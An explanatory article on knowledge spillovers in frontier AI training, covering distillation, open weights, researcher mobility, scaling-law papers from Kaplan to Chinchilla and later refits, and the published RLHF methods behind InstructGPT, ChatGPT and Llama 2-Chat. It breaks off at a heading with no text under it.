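# How published research and proof of feasibility from frontier AI training help later developers

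## What can a follower learn from another developer's training run?

A company that trains a new artificial-intelligence model makes the next company's work easier, whether or not it intends to. Its researchers may publish the method, anyone with an account can see what the model does, and some of its staff eventually take jobs elsewhere. Economists call it a spillover when others benefit from one firm's research without paying for it. In AI, much of the interest is in spillovers from frontier developers to followers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Followers reach a capability after another developer has shown it. A company can lead in one capability and follow in another, and frontier developers also read their followers' papers.

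### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet and clean it. During pretraining, the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word or fragment more probable. This happens trillions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is better at continuing a text than at answering a question.

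Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Developers used reinforcement learning with automatic checks to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

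The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produce the released model. Before it, developers try ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, test which changes still help when the model grows, and train whole models that they never release. The spending on this earlier work is the exploration cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. Those two companies' stock-market filings disclose only total research spending, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each model needed, the price of renting chips and a guess at how efficiently the chips ran, and the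 margins of error are wide.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows what works could in principle avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu therefore predict that companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their computing budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction loosely, and Z.ai does not fit it. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, and without its video models the share spent on final runs drops to about 12%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind the video models. Denain and Wu themselves say that three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

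### What passes from one developer to another

A model's outputs are the most direct resource for a follower. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original sense, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which is much more informative than the single word it picks. Outsiders who query a closed model normally see only the finished text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people now also call training on that text "distillation", and the term is used in that looser sense here.

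Distillation can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The report also notes that distillation depends on having a teacher model, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward. On long tasks, a student model that has only copied successful transcripts may make a mistake that leads to a situation the transcripts never covered, where its next step is likely to be worse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this argument about models trained by reinforcement learning, and adds that a follower may approach a teacher's benchmark scores without acquiring its ability to recover from mistakes.

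Some developers go further and release the weights for anyone to download. With open weights, a follower can run, examine and further train a finished model without doing the pretraining itself. The release includes the data and the training procedure only if the developer chooses to add them. Developers share that information through method disclosure, meaning papers, and sometimes code, that describe the architecture, data, computing power and training steps. A disclosure can be anything from instructions that a competent team could follow to a few paragraphs that omit the important numbers.

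A follower can also learn from demonstrated feasibility, which is public knowledge that a capability exists, whether or not the follower knows how its makers achieved it. A research manager who knows that a goal is reachable can put the whole team on it and keep going after the first failures. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did in 1954.

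Finally, developers learn from each other when researchers change employer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself hired heavily from Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. Confidentiality agreements cover specific secrets, but as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, they do not stop researchers from taking general methods and an intuition for what tends to work to their next job. The best measurement of the effect comes from ordinary companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records to track AI workers moving between some 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired from others that had invested in AI, and the effect, adjusted for the number of workers, was two to three times as large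 as for conventional IT staff. The gain was large when recruits came from firms with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment, and small otherwise. It is unknown whether effects of this size hold among the handful of frontier laboratories.

This section covers what a follower can learn from published papers and from knowing that something has been done. It discusses distillation mainly because that could also explain followers' successes, and it includes open weights and staff moves between developers where they affect what a follower can learn.

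### Why knowledge escapes

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives a standard economic account of how ideas differ from machines. It classifies goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use prevents another's, and whether they are excludable, meaning the owner can keep others from using them. A chip is both, because it can run only one developer's job at a time and its owner can restrict access to it. A design is nonrival, because any number of firms can use it at once, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

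Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to design the drive again. If *A* stands for the design, *X* for the factory and workers, and *F* for output, then *F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*). In AI training, *A* is the training method and *X* is the chips, electricity and engineers' hours. A follower may get *A* for free, but it still has to pay for *X*. Borrowed knowledge can therefore cut the exploration cost, but it lowers the cost of the final training run only if it includes a cheaper way to train.

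How well a developer can exclude others depends on what it is trying to protect. It can keep the weights on its own servers and decline to publish the method. Outputs are harder to protect because selling access means handing them out, although a company can slow down or block accounts that seem to be harvesting them in bulk. Feasibility is the hardest to protect because a developer cannot sell a capability while concealing that it exists. Romer classes a skill, by contrast, as rival because it is tied to a person, who can work in only one place at a time. A researcher who moves to another firm takes her skill away from the old employer, but both firms then have what she remembers of a method.

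### Why borrowed knowledge is not free to use

A follower needs the ability to learn from published research, as well as access to it and a large number of chips. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two American scholars of innovation, proposed in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms do research both to invent things and to be able to learn from what others invent. They called this ability absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows.

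Cohen and Levinthal base part of their case on psychology. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what the concepts were for. Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms learn cumulatively too, and that a firm's own research matters most where the field moves fast, each finding builds on earlier ones, and much of the know-how is not written down. Frontier AI has all of these features. A published training method leaves dozens of choices open, and a team that has never trained a large model will struggle to tell which of them matter, or which recent papers to ignore.

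A firm also cannot simply buy the ability. Cohen and Levinthal observe that newly hired technical staff take time to become useful because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm and can be learned only by working there. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer what they call lockout, in which it no longer recognizes the signs that it should start again, and starting again becomes more and more expensive. A company that keeps up its research can be a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

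The statistical evidence for the theory is respectable, but old and indirect. Cohen and Levinthal studied 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the mid-1970s. They had no direct measure of how hard it was to learn in each industry, so they assumed that knowledge from basic science takes more work to apply than knowledge from applied science. As the theory predicts, research spending rose with the relevance of basic science but not with that of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms seemed to spend more on research where more knowledge leaked to competitors. Leaks are usually expected to lower research spending because they reduce the reward for inventing, but they also increase what a capable firm can learn from others. Aghion and Jaravel later used the same idea in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* to analyse why some countries catch up with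 richer ones while others fall further behind.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai look like an example of absorptive capacity. Both companies trail the frontier and could read everything frontier developers published, yet they still spent most of their research computing on something other than final runs. Epoch AI takes this to mean that spillovers have not removed the need for experiments, which seems right. But the filings do not show how many of those experiments reproduced other companies' ideas and how many tested new ones.

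### Four explanations for one result

A follower that matches a one- or two-year-old frontier model at a small fraction of the original development cost may have relied on a teacher model's outputs, published papers, the knowledge that it could be done, its own work, or some combination of these. Which of these mattered most determines how a frontier developer can protect its lead. If it was the outputs, the developer can guard access to its models. If it was the papers, it can stop publishing. If knowing that it could be done was enough, the developer can do very little short of keeping the model to itself. If it was the follower's own research, the developer did not have much to protect in the first place.

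On the day a developer launches a model, it proves that the capability is possible, starts selling the model's outputs and often publishes a technical report. A follower that catches up eight months later has had eight months to use all three, so the length of the lag alone is not enough to separate their effects.

They also multiply each other's effect, as absorptive capacity implies. In an invented example, a company needs fourteen months to reproduce a method with neither the paper nor a strong research team, twelve with either one alone, and two with both. Taking away either the paper or the team from a company that has both adds ten months. Those two losses add up to twenty months, although the whole saving was only twelve. There is no single correct way to divide the credit in a case like this, so statements such as "most of it was distillation" can be true on one way of counting and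 false on another.

Traces in a follower's model are limited evidence of what it was trained on. Testers found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but GLM-5 could equally have learned this from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web, which any developer who collects web pages will include unintentionally. Denain and Wu give the finding little weight for that reason. Followers seldom explain what data they used. Several are accused of large-scale distillation, and one of them, Moonshot AI, has neither confirmed nor denied using distilled data to train its Kimi K3 model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

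We can learn more from cases in which the developer withheld some information. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper in 2020 but did not release the weights. In 2024 it released o1, the first reasoning model, without disclosing the method or the raw chain of thought.

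## What did the scaling-law papers give to followers?

OpenAI in 2020 and Google's DeepMind in 2022 published formulas for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Neither company released the models it had trained to derive those formulas, so any benefit to followers came from the papers alone.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power (compute) used to train it. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. Researchers measure data in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads, and compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

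### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of text it processed at once, and the batch size, which is the amount of text it processes before each update to its weights. The loss fell along a smooth curve, and doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40, so followers had far fewer design choices to test.

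"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the industry built models in those proportions. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

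Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and found which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and varied model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Last, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. All three methods led them to recommend that model size and data grow at roughly the same rate.

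Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their scaling rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, since DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and made some smaller improvements. In a more controlled test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, the size given by Kaplan's rule.

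Hoffmann and colleagues thought OpenAI's answer differed from theirs because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the OpenAI result and correcting it one step at a time. In Kaplan's unadjusted fit, the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.88. The exponent fell to 0.70 when the researchers counted the work done in the model's last layer, to 0.60 when they corrected the warm-up at the start of training, and to 0.52 when they tuned the optimiser. They reached 0.52 without lowering the learning rate at the end of runs, so the schedule was probably not the main cause.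 *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used simulation and came to a similar conclusion. It found that data that obey DeepMind's law look like OpenAI's if one uses small models and leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. A follower who read Kaplan's paper in 2021 could hardly have spotted any of these problems without running experiments.

### How the formula divides a budget

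The formula from DeepMind's third method is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from limited model size, and the third is the added loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. DeepMind published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

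Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The compute *C* is therefore roughly 6*ND*. A developer with a fixed budget can replace *D* with *C*/6*N* and look for the *N* that gives the lowest loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, in other words, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more data. Solving for *N* and *D* gives

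$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are about equal, both outer exponents are about one half, and size and data grow together.

For a compute budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under twice what DeepMind used for Gopher, Kaplan's rule gives a model about eight times larger than Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters does, trained on about an eighth of the text. Kaplan's rule is that the best size is 1.3 billion parameters times compute to the power 0.73, with compute in units of 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. The rule refers to an idealised run with very small batches, which needs half the compute of a run at the batch size Kaplan's team recommended, so the budget counts as about 5,800 units. This gives a model of about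 725 billion parameters, with enough compute to train it on 230 billion tokens. DeepMind's first two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20 tokens per parameter. Training *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes compute *C* = 6*ND*, so setting *D* = 20*N* gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

Corrected constants, which researchers at Epoch AI later fitted to DeepMind's data, give a loss of 2.00 for Kaplan's split and 1.96 for Chinchilla's. This small gap matters because most of the loss is the part that no training can remove, and further reductions take a lot of compute. A well-divided run would reach 2.00 with about 2.6×10²³ FLOP, so a follower who took OpenAI's advice and never saw DeepMind's correction would have wasted roughly three-quarters of its compute. DeepMind's published constants put the waste at almost nine-tenths. The formula may even underestimate the loss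 for Kaplan's split, which has only 0.3 tokens per parameter. The few DeepMind runs with so little data ended with unusually high losses that the formula fits badly.

Microsoft and Nvidia's training run for Megatron-Turing NLG came close to this example. They trained the 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens, using about 8.6×10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla used about two-thirds as much compute and scored higher on all but one of the common-sense tests on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two models.

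### What the papers saved

A follower who had seen neither paper could have run the same kind of sweep with little compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later tried ten combinations of model size and data at each of eight budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3×10²⁰ FLOP. If those budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the 80 runs took about 4×10²¹ FLOP in total, less than half a percent of the budget in the example. The trial runs are therefore a small part of the saving.

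The guidance on model size was especially valuable because companies can usually afford only one full-scale training run. A follower who copied GPT-3's ratio of model size to training data might never have found out that a smaller model would have been better. Chinchilla's rule also made the final training run cheaper. DeepMind's paper included practical details such as Chinchilla's learning rate and batch size, and reported that performance suffers if the learning-rate schedule runs more than 25% longer than the training.

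Followers still had to find the training text. DeepMind published the proportions of its dataset, including 45% from its own collection of web pages and 30% from books, but not the dataset itself. Chinchilla's recommendation made this problem harder, because the follower in the example now needed 1.8 trillion tokens, compared with 230 billion under Kaplan's rule. The papers also did not come with software for training across thousands of chips. Scaling laws describe runs that go well, so they don't help an engineer whose loss spikes halfway through training. DeepMind's only evidence that its predictions held at large scale came from Gopher and Chinchilla.

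Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, found that the cost of replicating GPT-3 had fallen a great deal in two years. He credited cheaper computing, published information and open-source software. Even so, only well-funded companies, and collaborations that included companies, had built similar models, and he concluded that access to compute remained a promising point of control.

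### Checking the published numbers

The three methods in DeepMind's paper gave somewhat different results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. They had no table of DeepMind's measurements, so they reconstructed the data for 240 runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. Their refit kept the form of the equation but changed the constants to *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

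They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. First, DeepMind's software stopped searching for the best constants too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The early stop produced a margin of error so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

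For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the printed formula gives a best model size of 41 billion parameters, while the refit gives 96 billion. By the refit's estimate, a follower who used the printed formula would waste about a fifth of the compute. That is far less than the waste from following Kaplan, because the loss changes slowly near the best size. The correction also lowers the discovery's estimated compute saving for a model equal to GPT-3 from about threefold to 1.6-fold. Even the refit is imprecise above 10²⁶ FLOP, where Besiroglu and colleagues found that their data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

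DeepSeek fitted its own scaling laws rather than rely on the published constants, and reported them in *DeepSeek LLM* in January 2024. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, summarises the results. DeepSeek measured a model's size by the compute it needs per token, and found that the best size grows as the compute budget to the power 0.524, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.476. It also fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate, in which a tenfold increase in compute doubles the batch size and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. DeepMind had set both using existing rules of thumb, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) lists DeepSeek's work among several attempts to fill that gap.

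The table compares what each rule recommends for 10²⁴ FLOP. I converted DeepSeek's measure of model size to parameters by dividing by six, which is approximate.

| Source of the rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 725 billion | 0.23 trillion | 0.3 |
| DeepMind, 2022, rule of 20 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| DeepMind, 2022, printed formula | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 98 |
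| Epoch AI refit, 2024 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 110 billion | 1.5 trillion | 14 |

DeepSeek's answer is close to Chinchilla's, but DeepSeek also found that the best split between model size and training data depends on data quality, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. Better text favours a larger model and fewer tokens per parameter. DeepMind had concluded that the choice of dataset made little difference, because its second method gave similar exponents on a public web dataset and on computer code. If DeepSeek is right, a follower with different data can use DeepMind's method but should refit the constants.

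Refitting is often harder than it should be. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that they frequently left out details needed to reproduce them and only 19 of 42 came with analysis code. DeepMind's paper described its procedure better than most. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still uses that procedure, with the same grid of starting values that DeepMind listed in 2022.

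### Why LLaMA trained past the optimum

A company that expects many users is better off departing from the best split for training. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) pointed out that a smaller model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run. Meta trained models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, all from public sources. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size.

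Suppose a developer wants the quality of the 96-billion-parameter model in the table from a model half the size. By the refitted formula, it would have to train the smaller model on about 4.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 26% more compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model's savings offset the extra training compute once it has processed about 2.7 trillion tokens for users. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) analyzed this more fully in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. Meta again trained its smaller models this way in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

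These calculations become less reliable far from the usual ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving, but by less than a law fitted at ordinary ratios would predict. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested formulas fitted only to runs with the best split. At other ratios, DeepMind's type of formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained 50%. A follower who plans to copy Meta therefore needs some trial runs away from the best split.

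### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepMind's formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have a very large total number of parameters and still do little computation per token. The developer has to decide how many experts to leave idle for each token, and can't work that out from a formula with a single *N* for the number of parameters.

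An early law by Clark and colleagues in 2022 suggested that the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow, which would have been a reason for followers to stay with dense models. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that it underestimated the benefit, because all the runs behind it used the same number of tokens. In 2025 Abnar and colleagues proposed a broader law. As *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) sets it out, the law keeps DeepMind's formula and adds two terms to it:

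$$\frac{c}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d}{(1-S)^{\delta} N^{\gamma}}$$

*S* is the share of experts that are idle, and *N* now counts all parameters. The first new term describes how the share of idle experts alone affects the loss, and the second describes how that effect changes with the model's size. The remaining letters are fitted constants. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted nearly the same formula to new runs. At all five budgets it examined, models with a larger share of idle experts could reach a lower loss, using more parameters in total but fewer for each token. This is encouraging for anyone short of compute, but idle experts still take up memory, which a count of operations leaves out.

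Other papers deal with finer choices. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best share of compute to give the experts, rather than the attention layers that relate words to one another, rises with the compute budget. The loss gets clearly worse on either side of that share. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) found that the loss is almost flat near the best ratio of total to active parameters. A follower could sensibly use its trial runs to tune the first choice and copy the second. However, one of the main charts in *Holistic Scaling Laws* is for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the budget in the earlier example, so a large developer would want to check before relying on either result.

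### Reinforcement learning

Developers had no comparable law for reinforcement learning until recently, even as they spent more and more compute on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a team from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips to look for one. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

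$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The letters have new meanings here. *R*₀ is the share of test problems the model solves before this training, and *R_C* is the share it solves after training with compute *C*. *A* is the ceiling that this share approaches, *B* sets how steeply the share rises, and *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.

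The team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run and extended it to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. According to the team, DeepSeek also used 100,000 chip-hours, on older chips, to train its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning.

For followers, the comparison of training recipes may be more valuable than the curve. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes have different performance ceilings, and that a recipe that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. Small batches, for example, do better early in training but worse later. Computing the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Both this fix and the final recipe's loss function came from MiniMax.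 Meta's researchers say they combined existing methods rather than inventing new ones, so here a much larger company was learning from a follower's publications.

A follower cannot copy the curve's constants, because the curve holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. A developer has to start its own run before it can predict how that run will end. Khatri and colleagues left laws that cover different model sizes to future work. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) made some progress on such laws by fitting one to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and using it to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics.

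Forecasts for reinforcement learning still do not extend far beyond the compute used in the experiments behind them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve usually levels off only late in training, at a point most developers with limited compute cannot reach, and that a simple logarithmic curve fits the earlier part equally well. Forecasts from both curves were highly reliable up to twice the compute used to fit them in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. By contrast, DeepMind used fixed-budget experiments of up to 3×10²¹ FLOP to choose the size of a model that took almost 200 times as much compute to train.

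## What did the papers on training with human feedback give to followers?

Scaling laws help a developer train a good base model, but the model still needs post-training before it reliably does what a user asks. OpenAI, at first with DeepMind, published a method for this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three papers between 2017 and 2022. Followers got a nearly complete account of the method but only part of the data.

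### From video clips to customers' requests

The earliest of these papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without a scoring rule. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A separate neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to earn high scores from that network. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour, and the network judged the rest.

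In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by about five points. In an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor, so the team wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking that the labellers' judgments matched their own. They also released their dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

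In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which extended the method to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers gave its models. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

### How the three steps work

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

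In the second step, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number *r* for the quality of an answer. If *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the answer a labeller preferred and *y*₂ the other one, the loss for that pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

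The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers *y*₁, much as a gap in Elo ratings gives a chess player's odds of winning. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the weights more. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the gap.

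The third step is reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model according to whether the score was higher or lower than expected. PPO limits how much one update can change the language model. It also needs another network, the value function, to estimate the expected score.

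A model trained this way can drift towards strange answers that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model has never seen anything like them. OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty also keeps the model from settling on a single style of answer.

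Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. OpenAI had chosen and instructed these labellers, but a second group who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as often. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A follower with a mediocre base model could conclude that a little post-training would please users more than making the model a hundred times larger, at least on requests like those of OpenAI's customers.

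Ouyang and colleagues also reported several problems that followers could avoid. Their reward model overfitted after one pass through the shuffled pairs of responses, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable to train, so they used one with 6 billion. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, and mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the decline.

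### ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat

OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The InstructGPT methods had been public for nine months when AIwire (2022), a trade publication, reported on ChatGPT in early December.

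Meta followed the published method closely for Llama 2-Chat, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It took the reward model's loss from Ouyang and colleagues and the reinforcement-learning setup, including the drift penalty, from Stiennon and colleagues. Meta also changed the loss to require a wider gap in scores when annotators marked the preferred answer as clearly better, and it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Until the last version, which added PPO, Meta had the model write many answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned on those.

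Meta still had to pay for most of the data. It collected 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons, and used public comparisons from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to get started. Older comparisons became less useful as the model improved, because its answers grew unlike those the reward model was trained on, so Meta gathered new comparisons every week using its latest versions. Its reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 63.2% of Meta's own test pairs, compared with 53.8% for a public reward model from the Open Assistant project and 58.6% for GPT-4. The test pairs came from the same annotation effort as the training data, which favours Meta's model.

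In July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared, Meta reported that human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, called a tie on 31.5%, and so preferred ChatGPT on the remaining 32.5%. None of the roughly 4,000 prompts tested coding or reasoning, and Llama 2 was well behind on coding benchmarks. Published methods and a large annotation budget were therefore enough to roughly match ChatGPT in ordinary conversation.

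### What the papers left out

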